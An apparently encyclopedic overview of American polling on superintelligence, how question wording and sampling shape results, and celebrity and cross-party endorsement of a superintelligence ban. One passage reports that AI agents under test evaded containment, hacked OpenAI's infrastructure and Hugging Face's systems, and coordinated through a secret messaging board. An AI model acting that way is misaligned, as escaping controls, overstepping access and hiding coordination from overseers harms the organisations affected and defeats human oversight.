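# Public opinion on superintelligence, and celebrity, religious and cross-party endorsement in AI policy

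## Superintelligence, opinion polls and endorsements: the basic terms

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would outperform all humans at most or all cognitive tasks. Several of the largest AI companies want to build it, and the US debate over whether the law should let them has moved from computer science into opinion polls, churches, celebrity campaigns and Congress. In polls, most Americans say they want government to slow or regulate advanced AI. Since October 2025, entertainers, clergy, scientists and politicians of left and right have called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence by signing the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, also publishes polls on AI and has a stake in their results. It is much less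 clear whether public opinion or these endorsements change what governments do.

### What superintelligence means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "superintelligence" its current sense in 2014, when he used it for any intellect far better than people in practically every field they care about. A program that beats every human at only one thing is too narrow to qualify. For that reason, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, rule out AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Today's chatbots and coding assistants are fairly broad, and Genewein and colleagues grant that current models already beat people in many respects, but they fall short because their abilities are uneven. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the frontier of AI abilities as jagged, meaning that the same system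 can excel at some tasks and do badly at others, often in confusing ways.

"Human-level" AI, which the industry usually calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), is less capable than superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues define it as a system about as good as the median person at most cognitive tasks. "Expert-level" AI is more capable than that. On a scale by Morris and colleagues, restated in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), an "expert" system matches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults, a "virtuoso" system matches the 99th, and only a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

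Definitions differ on how far a superintelligence must surpass humans, and the DeepMind report sets the bar very high. Its superintelligence would reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. Pollsters set a lower bar. For the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm Bryson Gillette had 2,000 American adults read short descriptions before they answered. "Expert-level AI" performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, such as running a research project from start to finish and diagnosing patients as well as a specialist. "Superhuman AI" significantly exceeds the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, such as inventing new technologies and designing still better AI. These labels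 correspond to what people often call "AGI" and "superintelligence", according to the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

A survey respondent might take "superintelligence" to mean a machine better than the best human, while a DeepMind researcher might take it to mean one better than an entire research field. The public debate mostly uses the less demanding definition.

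### Why it became a public question

The companies did much of this themselves by naming superintelligence as a goal. The survey description just mentioned told respondents that Meta and OpenAI had both stated that they intend to build superhuman AI. Some researchers responded with warnings about loss of control, which a United Nations scientific panel described in September 2026 as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked a summit audience that November how people could keep power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. A real case had already occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models working as agents, which carry out long tasks on computers by themselves.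 OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how they got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI asked two research firms, METR and Redwood Research, to study the episode. Their 91-page analysis centres on a secret messaging board through which the agents coordinated the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

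The break-in did not involve a superintelligence, and OpenAI had been running the models with reduced safeguards, so it is indirect evidence about far more capable machines. But newspaper readers can picture a break-in at a real company, unlike most of the scenarios that researchers worry about. Some expected dates for superintelligence have also moved closer. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that some experts think it may arrive as soon as 2027. Genewein and colleagues are more guarded, and think progress could keep accelerating or could run into the natural limits of current methods by the end of the decade.

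### How a poll works

A poll estimates what a whole population thinks from the answers of a small part of it, and its accuracy depends heavily on how the pollster found those people. Online pollsters often use panels, which are standing groups of people who have agreed to answer surveys. A probability panel recruits by random sampling, usually from a list of home addresses or telephone numbers that covers most of the population. An opt-in panel takes volunteers, who come through advertisements or reward sites or sign up on their own.

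*Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023), from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, checked three probability panels and three opt-in samples against 28 benchmarks on subjects such as voting, work and health. Nearly all the benchmarks came from official records or large federal surveys. The probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8, but the errors varied a lot by subject. Opt-in samples put the share of adults receiving food stamps 16 points too high, yet all six samples came close on how people had voted in the 2020 presidential election. It's hard to know whether polls on superintelligence have large or small errors, because there is no official record of opinions to check them against.

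Pollsters partly correct for unrepresentative samples by weighting. They give more weight to answers from groups that are underrepresented in the sample and less to answers from groups that are overrepresented. Suppose women make up 60% of a sample but 51% of the population, and 70% of women and 50% of men favour some law. The raw result is 62% in favour, and weighting each sex by its share of the population lowers it to about 60%. Weighting only corrects for traits that the pollster knows to weight on. An interviewee in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *When to quote survey results* describes an online survey in which the young men looked oddly urban, white and educated. The client eventually worked out that all of them had come in through online gaming, so changing the weight of their answers would not have made them representative of young men.

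Even a perfectly random sample will differ from the population by chance. The margin of error puts a number on this; Kennedy and Atske (2026), in *How precise are polls really?*, call it "wiggle room". If a share *p* of a random sample of *n* people gives some answer, the usual formula is:

margin = 1.96 × √( *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n* )

The margin of error is widest when a sample splits evenly. For an evenly split sample of 1,000 people, *p* × (1 − *p*) is 0.25. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00025, and the square root of that is 0.0158. Multiplying by 1.96, the factor for 95% confidence, gives 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. If half the sample favours a ban, the true share is probably between 47% and 53%. The 95% confidence level means that if the pollster ran the same survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would be within 3.1 points of the true share. To halve the margin, the pollster needs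 four times as many people.

Several common uses of polls need a wider margin than the one in the headline.

- **Subgroups.** A national sample of 1,067 contains about 160 Hispanic adults if it mirrors the population, and for them alone the margin is about 8 points, as Pew works out in Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error*. The same goes for any religious or partisan group of similar size.
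- **Change over time.** Both polls in a comparison carry their own error. With 1,000 people in each, a rise from 60% to 64% is still within what chance could produce.
- **Weighted samples.** Weighting makes results less biased but also more variable, an increase that statisticians call the design effect. If it raises the variance by half, the 3.1 points above become 3.8.

Not every pollster accounts for weighting when calculating the margin of error. The Future of Life Institute survey has a stated margin of error of 2.2 points, which is what the formula for a simple random sample gives for 2,000 people. Bryson Gillette weighted the sample, so the real margin is presumably somewhat larger.

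The margin-of-error formula doesn't apply to opt-in samples, because they aren't drawn at random. Any margin reported for them rests on modelling assumptions, as Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* explains. No margin of error covers people the survey never reaches, answers that aren't candid, or the effect of question wording. Gigafact's *Do most election polls have a higher margin of error* cites a study of 4,221 late-campaign polls in which the real margin was 6 or 7 points, about double the usual 3. Election results expose such errors within days, but there is almost never a comparable check on a policy poll.

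Policy polls are still useful despite this. If 70% of a sample favours a rule, even a seven-point error leaves a comfortable majority, but with 52% in favour, an error of that size could change which side is larger.

### From a famous name to a law

An endorsement is a public statement by a person or organisation in support of a policy, cause or candidate. A cross-sector endorsement is one signed by people from different fields, such as a physicist, a bishop, an actor and a retired admiral. Organisers hope that well-known signatories will attract media coverage and public attention, which may or may not change opinion on the policy or lead lawmakers to act.

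Success at one link in the chain is weak evidence of success at the next. A statement can get heavy news coverage for a day without changing the polls, and a policy with large majorities behind it can sit in committee for years. Influence can also skip links, as when a singer testifies at a hearing or a pastor phones a senator without the wider public knowing. Sometimes lawmakers act first, and coverage and public opinion follow. Cause and effect are therefore hard to establish. When a law follows a celebrity campaign, the campaign may have contributed a lot or nothing, and the order of events alone isn't enough to determine which.

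Political scientists describe parts of the chain in terms of agendas. The media agenda is the set of issues that news outlets cover, the public agenda is the set that people think important, and the policy agenda is the set that lawmakers take up. Being on an agenda means that an issue gets attention, not that a particular side is winning. For example, a senator who holds a hearing on superintelligence to argue against a ban still puts the subject on the policy agenda.

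A related term is salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, especially when they vote. It is separate from the direction of opinion, and ordinary poll questions mostly fail to measure it. Someone may tell a pollster that she strongly supports banning superintelligence, then choose between candidates on prices and health care without considering AI. A legislator who suspects that most of a pro-ban majority votes this way can ignore that majority with little political risk. Pollsters can measure salience better by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country or the issues that will decide their vote.

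An elite cue is a signal from a known person or party that people use to form an opinion on a subject they know little about. Most voters have no time to study AI, but they can adopt the position of a party, preacher or scientist they trust. A cue works only if it reaches voters, they recognise its source, and they think that source is worth following on the subject. Fame guarantees only that they recognise the source. Cues can also repel people, as when a voter likes an idea less after hearing that the other party's leaders support it. This is one reason to gather signatures from both left and right, since readers then can't easily associate the proposal with the opposing party.

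Cues such as endorsements seem likely to matter for opinion on superintelligence, because few Americans claim advanced knowledge of AI. But if most people already favour strict rules, an endorsement can change fewer minds, and more plausibly makes existing supporters care more. Researchers therefore need different evidence to show that an endorsement won attention and that it changed minds. They can measure attention by counting news stories or web searches before and after a statement. The cleanest way to measure persuasion is an experiment in which a random half of respondents see a proposal with a famous person's name attached and the other half see the same proposal without it. Researchers then compare support between the two groups. Such experiments need large samples. With 1,000 people split into two groups of 500, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 6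 points, so the experiment would often miss a true effect of 3 points.

Endorsing a candidate also differs from endorsing a policy. Someone who endorses a candidate asks people to vote on a fixed date, in a contest where party labels already give most voters the information they want, and officials count the result. There is usually no public vote on a prohibition of superintelligence. Supporters can sign something, write to a representative, or consider the issue when voting in an election that involves many others. Because a new policy may lack a party label, a celebrity might be able to influence opinion on it more than opinion on a well-known politician, but turning that opinion into a law takes more steps. Studies of celebrities in election campaigns can help in judging the new AI campaigns, but their numbers should not be applied directly.

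## What the public says about advanced AI

How much an endorsement can change minds depends partly on what people already think. By autumn 2026, most Americans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast and that a slowdown would be good, though few wanted to stop development altogether. Many also saw AI as a threat to human survival, but more expected hacking and job losses. The pollsters mostly asked about "AI" in general, whereas the Future of Life Institute had described superhuman AI to its respondents a year earlier. The autumn polls are therefore better evidence of a general mood than of support for banning superintelligence.

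### The polls of autumn 2026

Pollsters ran at least eight national surveys on AI between mid-September and mid-October 2026, most of them during a burst of alarming news. A researcher at the AI company Anthropic had just publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the companies' calls, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. This coverage may have pushed the numbers up for a few weeks, but only later polls can show whether it did.

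Between 24 and 28 September, the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults from its probability panel about the pace of AI development in the US. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought the technology was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Another 27% chose "about right", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. The margin of error was 2.9 points, so "too fast" was almost certainly the majority view.

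People may think AI is moving too fast without wanting anyone to slow it down. Reuters/Ipsos came closer to the policy question in a four-day online poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. In that poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing. Almost a third weren't sure or didn't answer, and campaigners on either side could still win many of them over.

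When CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September, very few chose to stop AI completely, and many more chose to slow it down (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). This is partly because people expect benefits. Many of the CBS respondents thought AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs, and 57% of Americans in an Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey from February and March expected it to have a positive effect on medical research. The CBS poll has a weaker sample than AP-NORC's because YouGov recruits volunteers, but nothing in the polls with better samples contradicts its main result.

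The London firm Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know. This can be reconciled with the CBS result, because a pause is temporary and the answers that Blaze Media lists include nothing between pausing and continuing. Someone who would have told CBS "slow down" had to choose one or the other, or say that they didn't know.

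Most CBS respondents thought that the US needs to develop AI to be competitive and must do so faster than China, which is hard to reconcile with a slowdown unless China slows down too. But when pollsters have made people choose between caution and staying ahead, large majorities have chosen caution. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important for the US to ensure that AI is developed safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. A Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters had found a similar split in December 2025, with 8 in 10 favouring a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferring rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Only 43% of Americans call US leadership in AI extremely or very important, according to the Pew Research Center.

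Support is higher still for rules that stop short of a slowdown. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of respondents wanted to make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, according to Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos polled 2,545 adults on a probability panel between 9 and 13 October. Two-thirds said the federal government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, and 22% thought it was doing about the right amount, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In June and July, before the autumn's news, the Annenberg Public Policy Center had already found that 68% thought the government was doing "too little".

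These polls suggest that safety standards are the most popular option, followed by a slowdown, then a pause, with a complete stop far behind. This order is approximate because no single poll offered all four.

### Where extinction ranks among the fears

In 2026, pollsters asked in several different ways whether AI could destroy or threaten humanity, and the share of people who agreed ranged from about a quarter to nearly three-quarters.

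| Poll | Respondents | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | 1,202 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, early October | Voters | AI could threaten humankind's future | 62% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |
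| The Argument, 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |

The figures are compatible because the answers mean different things. A person who is "somewhat concerned" about extinction may think it very improbable. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) splits the Quinnipiac figure into 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned. In the Politico poll, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and 20% saw a significant risk, for a total of 37%, and another 26% saw a moderate risk. The three September and October polls that allow for degrees of worry therefore agree fairly well. Between 33% and 38% of Americans seem to take extinction seriously, and a slightly smaller group thinks it is possible. The 73% in the headline of Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial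 Intelligence* (2026) is correct, but it is the share of people who are at least somewhat concerned, not the share who expect a catastrophe.

The ABC poll is the most useful one for ranking, since the same survey covered five dangers with the same answer scale. The shares who saw a "high risk" were:

1. AI hacking secure computer systems, 73%
2. The elimination of many jobs, 65%
3. People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, 62%
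4. Greater economic inequality, 54%
5. Human extinction, 33%

Extinction ranks last among the dangers by a wide margin. Still, 34% of people saw a high risk of extinction, the same share that saw a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier. Far fewer saw a big chance of AI making people more productive (20%) or creating many new jobs (13%). ABC's respondents rated how likely each danger was, not how much it mattered, so someone who rated the risk of hacking "high" and extinction "moderate" could sensibly worry more about extinction.

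The Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI's models carried out in July may well have helped put hacking first in ABC's October ranking, but the older polls used different lists, so their rankings can't be compared directly. In August 2025, Reuters/Ipsos asked 4,446 adults about a set of worries. Political chaos ranked first, at 77%, followed by permanent job losses at 71%, the loss of human relationships to AI companions at about two-thirds, and the electricity that AI needs at 61%, according to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025). Political chaos wasn't among the five worries on ABC's list, so its absence from the October ranking doesn't show that concern about it fell. Job loss is the only fear near the top of both lists.

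People are also more afraid of other people using AI than of AI acting alone. Most CBS respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. The computer scientist Brian O'Neill drew the same conclusion from the Quinnipiac data. The campaign against superintelligence argues mainly about loss of control, but a voter who worries mainly about criminals using chatbots might prefer stricter rules on today's products to a ban on future ones.

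People respond strongly when pollsters use the word "control." About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. About as many said the same of protecting workers, but only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or medical priority. Between 45% and 54% wouldn't use it for those decisions at all. These decisions don't involve superintelligence, but the findings suggest that the demand for control is more than a reaction to science fiction.

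People also see threats other than AI to humanity's survival. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war led with 55%, while 34% chose climate change and 26% a pandemic (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). People can believe AI is dangerous without treating it as a priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) found that only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues.

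### What has changed since 2018

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran one of the first careful surveys of American opinion on advanced AI in 2018. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. About 31% supported developing it, 27% opposed it, and roughly four in ten took neither side.

Opinion probably did shift dramatically between this result and the 55% to 13% of September 2026, but the two questions are too different to show by how much. Zhang and Dafoe asked whether people supported building a particular kind of machine, while Reuters/Ipsos asked whether it would be good to slow down a whole technology, and a person could answer yes to both. Measuring change reliably requires the same pollster to repeat the same question to the same kind of sample, and several such series exist.

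| Question | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (May 2026) |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
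| Pew: AI will mean fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| Gallup: AI will reduce US jobs over 10 years | 73% (2025) | 79% (May 2026) |
| Quinnipiac: AI will mean fewer job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |

Pew has the longest series. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, McClain and Park (2026) describe Americans as increasingly worried over the years. That is true of the whole period, but almost all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. Roser points out that Pew's 2021 question had slightly different wording, but the jump came after that. The national figure has since stayed within two points of about 51%. Although the national figure has been stable, concern has risen by 10 points among Democrats and fallen by 10 among Republicans since 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Democrats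 are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026).

Gallup's series, run with Bentley University, shows a different trend over the same years. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who say AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Quoting only the rise leaves out the earlier fall. Pew and Gallup both use random samples, so neither result is easy to dismiss. The difference may come from the questions. Pew asks about a feeling, while Gallup asks people to judge harm and good, and a person could judge AI less harshly while remaining uneasy about it.

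Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that the share of Americans expecting harm from AI in Quinnipiac's poll had risen 11 points in the year to March 2026, to 55%. In September, after the Hugging Face break-in, the resignations and the calls for a slowdown, it was 53%. The two polls had about 1,400 and 1,200 respondents, so chance could easily produce a two-point gap, and the result is best read as no change. In Reuters/Ipsos polling, the share who think AI has a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. With samples of around 1,300, that rise could also be chance. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes the September mood more strongly in its title, but on the repeated Quinnipiac and Reuters/Ipsos questions,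 a summer of frightening news had little or no effect.

The belief that AI could threaten humanity seems just as stable. Reuters/Ipsos found that 62% of voters held it in October 2026, almost the same share as in August 2025. Some earlier figures are higher. In 2023, 76% of voters in a poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, said AI could eventually threaten human existence. The 14-point gap doesn't measure a fall in fear, because the two pollsters used different samples and wording, and "eventually" covers a very long time.

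The evidence of a recent increase in fear about AI is strongest for jobs. Three organisations with separate samples found this increase, and all three had finished their fieldwork before the events of July. In Quinnipiac's surveys, the share who fear that AI will make their own job obsolete also rose, from 21% to 30%, according to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026). When people make predictions about the labour market in general, they can simply repeat what they have seen in the news, but they presumably think a bit harder about their own job.

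Comparing polls with different wording is still useful, but only for checking the direction of opinion. Roser collected five surveys from 2026 that all used random samples, and in each of them more Americans were negative about AI than positive. The size of the negative group varied a great deal. When ABC's respondents had to say whether AI was good or bad for society, 57% said bad. On Gallup's question, 39% were negative and 52% chose the middle answer of equal harm and good. Because the two questions offered different answers, the 18-point difference does not show that opinion worsened between May and October.

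### Age and gender

Younger Americans are more pessimistic about AI than older ones in most of the recent polls. In the ABC survey, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 59% of those in their thirties and 53% of those aged 40 and over. AP-NORC also found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. In polls by the AI Policy Institute, however, older people have been more worried.

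Timing could explain a good part of the conflict, because young adults' views have changed very quickly. In 2021, 31% of under-30s told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI. By June 2026 it was 55%, an increase of 24 points (Axios, *AI optimism fades among young adults*, 2026). In Gallup's polls, young adults were less negative about AI than adults overall in 2023 but more negative by 2025. In 2023, 30% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 40% of all adults. The figures were 36% and 31% in 2025, and 47% and 39% in 2026.

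Answers also depend on the subject of the question, and young people are most negative about what AI will do to their own lives and prospects. In Pew Research Center's *Younger adults are more wary of AI's potential impact on society* (2026), based on a February survey, they were more likely than older groups to expect a negative effect on both society and themselves. In June, 73% of under-30s told Pew that AI would mean fewer jobs, as did 63% of people aged 65 and over, according to Mint's *73% of young Americans fear AI will mean fewer jobs*. The figures were 74% for ages 30–49 and 72% for ages 50–64, so the main divide on jobs is between people of working age and people who have mostly retired.

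The age pattern is different again for government regulation, which the youngest and oldest respondents favoured most in Annenberg's summer survey. "Too little regulation" was the answer of 74% of under-30s, 64% of people aged 30 to 49, 67% of those aged 50 to 64, and 70% of those over 65. The youngest group had only 213 people and the oldest 289, so each figure has a margin of error of five or six points, and the four-point gap between them could be chance. In Annenberg's survey a few months earlier, the oldest group was three points ahead. The AI Policy Institute asks a lot about catastrophic dangers and regulation, and comparatively little about careers. If older people are about as keen on regulation as the young, small differences in wording or sampling could put either group ahead.

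Poll samples of young adults deserve particular suspicion. Roser left opt-in panels out of his comparison, and cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its probability panel, 3% agreed. Polls of voters also miss many young people whom a survey of all adults would include. These problems don't prove that the AI Policy Institute's age pattern is wrong, but the recent probability surveys of adults are a better guide, and in most of them young people are gloomier than older adults.

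This pessimism exists alongside heavy use of AI. In the Fox News poll of December 2025, voters under 30 were three times as likely as those over 65 to use AI at least monthly. Concern among these younger voters had risen by 13 points in two years, nearly twice the rise among voters as a whole. In Annenberg's data, 63% of heavy AI users thought there was too little regulation, compared with 71% of non-users. Familiarity with AI may slightly reduce demand for regulation, but AI companies can't count on it to make the public comfortable.

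The evidence on gender is more limited. Women were more likely than men to favour a slower pace in the December Fox News poll, and their worry had grown by 9 points over two years. In April 2026, 60% of women without a college degree viewed AI unfavourably, against 54% of all voters, according to Fox News' *Meta’s $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce* (2026). In December, there was no gender gap on whether AI would increase income inequality. Although women were more likely to favour a slower pace, they leaned towards the tech industry itself when Fox asked who should oversee AI, as did younger voters, while men and voters over 65 leaned towards Congress.

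CBS found that views on AI didn't closely follow age or party. Expectations about work were a better guide, and people who thought AI would take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other respects. A single survey can't show whether worry about jobs makes people more pessimistic about AI's other effects or whether some people are just pessimistic about AI in general.

### Trust, and when people expect superintelligence

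In the Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey (AI, Morality, and Sentience), the median American respondent expected superintelligence in about five years, or around 2028. It's unclear how much thought respondents gave the question, but their answers suggest that many people who tell pollsters they want AI slowed down expect it to be a problem within their own lifetimes.

In the same survey, respondents who trusted AI companies or the technology itself were less inclined to support slowing AI down or banning advanced systems, while those who trusted the government were more inclined to. People who saw greater risks also wanted more regulation. These correlations don't show that losing trust in a company makes someone support a ban. But it makes sense that people would be less interested in a law if they already trust companies to behave well or don't trust the government to.

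Trust in AI companies is low. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the people who run them. Gallup asks about businesses in general. In 2026, 27% of Americans trusted them "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before. Among adults under 30, the share with at least some trust fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with none rose from 29% to 41%. If the AIMS pattern still holds, this should increase young adults' support for restrictions.

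But the public doesn't much trust politicians to handle AI either. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job, while 23% trusted the Democrats to do better and 21% the Republicans. In the ABC poll, about half trusted neither. Voters in the December Fox News poll were divided over who should oversee AI, with 28% choosing the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. So a large majority wants more to be done, but most people don't agree on who should do it. Campaigners might see this as an opening for scientists, clergy or others from outside politics. The same distrust could equally make people doubt that a prohibition would work, and polls that measure only support for one don't capture that doubt.

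### Opinion in other countries

*Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025, and that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. The question was about AI in daily life, and people who like everyday uses of AI might still object to machines that outperform everyone, so the results don't show whether people abroad would also be less worried about superintelligence.

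In Europe, fear of losing work to AI is highest among younger, lower-income and less-educated workers, according to a European Commission survey reported in The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026). The pattern is partly similar in the US, where young people have become more worried about jobs and voters from households with incomes of $100,000 or more are among the groups that view AI favourably. A prohibition on superintelligence would need other governments to take part, and American majorities are weak evidence of what voters in those countries would accept.

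## How question wording changes support for banning superintelligence

Most of the polls above asked about AI in general. When pollsters ask whether anyone should build superintelligence, or anything stronger than today's systems, the answers depend heavily on the wording. Support among Americans for some version of "don't build it yet" has ranged from 21% to 82%. The 21% chose a temporary ban over mandatory safety standards, while the 82% agreed with a statement that came with no alternative.

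### The 64% who are "not bought in"

The Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence* together with a poll in which 64% of adults seemed to agree with the statement. Bryson Gillette surveyed the 2,000 respondents between 29 September and 5 October 2025. They read the definition of superhuman AI and then some background. They were told that many AI researchers believe the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, because the systems could speed up their own improvement. The text ended by describing a controversy in which proponents argue that superhuman AI would bring "enormous benefits" and critics warn of "extreme risks".

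The last line is balanced, but the one about months or weeks introduces a fast, self-driven takeoff to people who may never have thought of one, without mentioning researchers who doubt it. Still, pollsters have to explain "superintelligence", since many respondents would otherwise picture a slightly better chatbot.

Respondents also rated six benefits and six risks of superhuman AI. Sixty-seven percent called solving major scientific challenges a good reason to develop it, and 66% called potential human extinction a good reason not to. If the questionnaire followed the order of the published report, respondents had just been thinking about both cures and abundance and extinction and loss of control when they said how development should proceed, so it's hard to say which way this pushed their answers.

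The main question offered several answers, which the pollster then sorted into groups. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits the 64% into its two parts. (The Future of Life Institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher, as the article discloses.)

| Answer on superhuman AI | Share of adults | Pollster's label |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% | Not bought in |
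| Develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% | Not bought in |
| Intermediate group | 16% | Ambiguous |
| Develop it through normal business processes | about 11% | Bought in |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% | Bought in |
| Everyone else | about 4% | None |

The 11% and the 4% are subtractions from rounded figures, so either could be off by a point.

"Not bought in" is short for not bought into continued development under current conditions. The label fits both the 30% who reject the technology outright and the 34% who would accept it once someone has confirmed that it is safe. Some of the 34% may expect this to happen soon and look forward to the result. Adding the groups together is reasonable if the question is whether companies should go ahead today, but less reasonable as evidence of support for a long prohibition.

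The position attributed to the 64% also matches the statement only loosely. The statement would keep a prohibition in place until there is both broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) describes the 64% as wanting "scientific agreement" that superintelligence is safe and controllable, while the pollster's report mentions only confirmation. Neither description includes public buy-in. The blogger thezvi, who signed the statement, nevertheless treats the 64% as agreeing with it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. A fair reading is that most respondents agreed with the statement's general idea.

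Respondents paid some attention to which technology they were judging. For expert-level AI, 17% said never, 40% said only after confirmation, 22% were ambiguous and 17% were supportive. The share saying never was nearly twice as large for superhuman AI. If respondents had answered at random or opposed anything called AI, their answers to the two questions should have been similar.

### "73% want strong regulation"

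In a separate set of questions, respondents rated several approaches to advanced AI from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose". According to the Future of Life Institute, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 12% opposed it. Support was about the same for regulation "like pharmaceuticals", with extensive testing before deployment. An "immediate pause" until the technology is proven safe had 64% support. The "not bought in" share is also 64%, but it comes from a different question.

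Respondents could support as many approaches as they liked. "Regulation like software" came third overall, although software is regulated far more lightly than drugs. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, yet 52% supported unrestricted development. Since heavily regulated development had at least as much support, at least 4% of this group must have supported both, and the true overlap is probably larger. The two positions are hard to reconcile, so some of these people were presumably agreeing with whatever sounded sensible.

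"Slow, heavily regulated" also combines two ideas, so someone who wants strict rules but no slowdown has to accept or reject both. The press release calls this support for "robust regulation", a milder phrase than the one respondents rated. The institute may have understated its result, since more people might have supported robust rules without the word "slow".

### Who is in Tegmark's 95%?

The institute also reported that only 5% of Americans support the "status quo of fast, unregulated development". This 5% chose "as quickly as possible", which the institute equates with the status quo because the leading companies openly say they are racing. But the pollster classed 16% as bought in, meaning that they accept development under current conditions. Most of them chose normal business processes, which arguably describes how AI companies work better than "as quickly as possible" does. Support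 for the status quo is therefore closer to 16% than to 5%.

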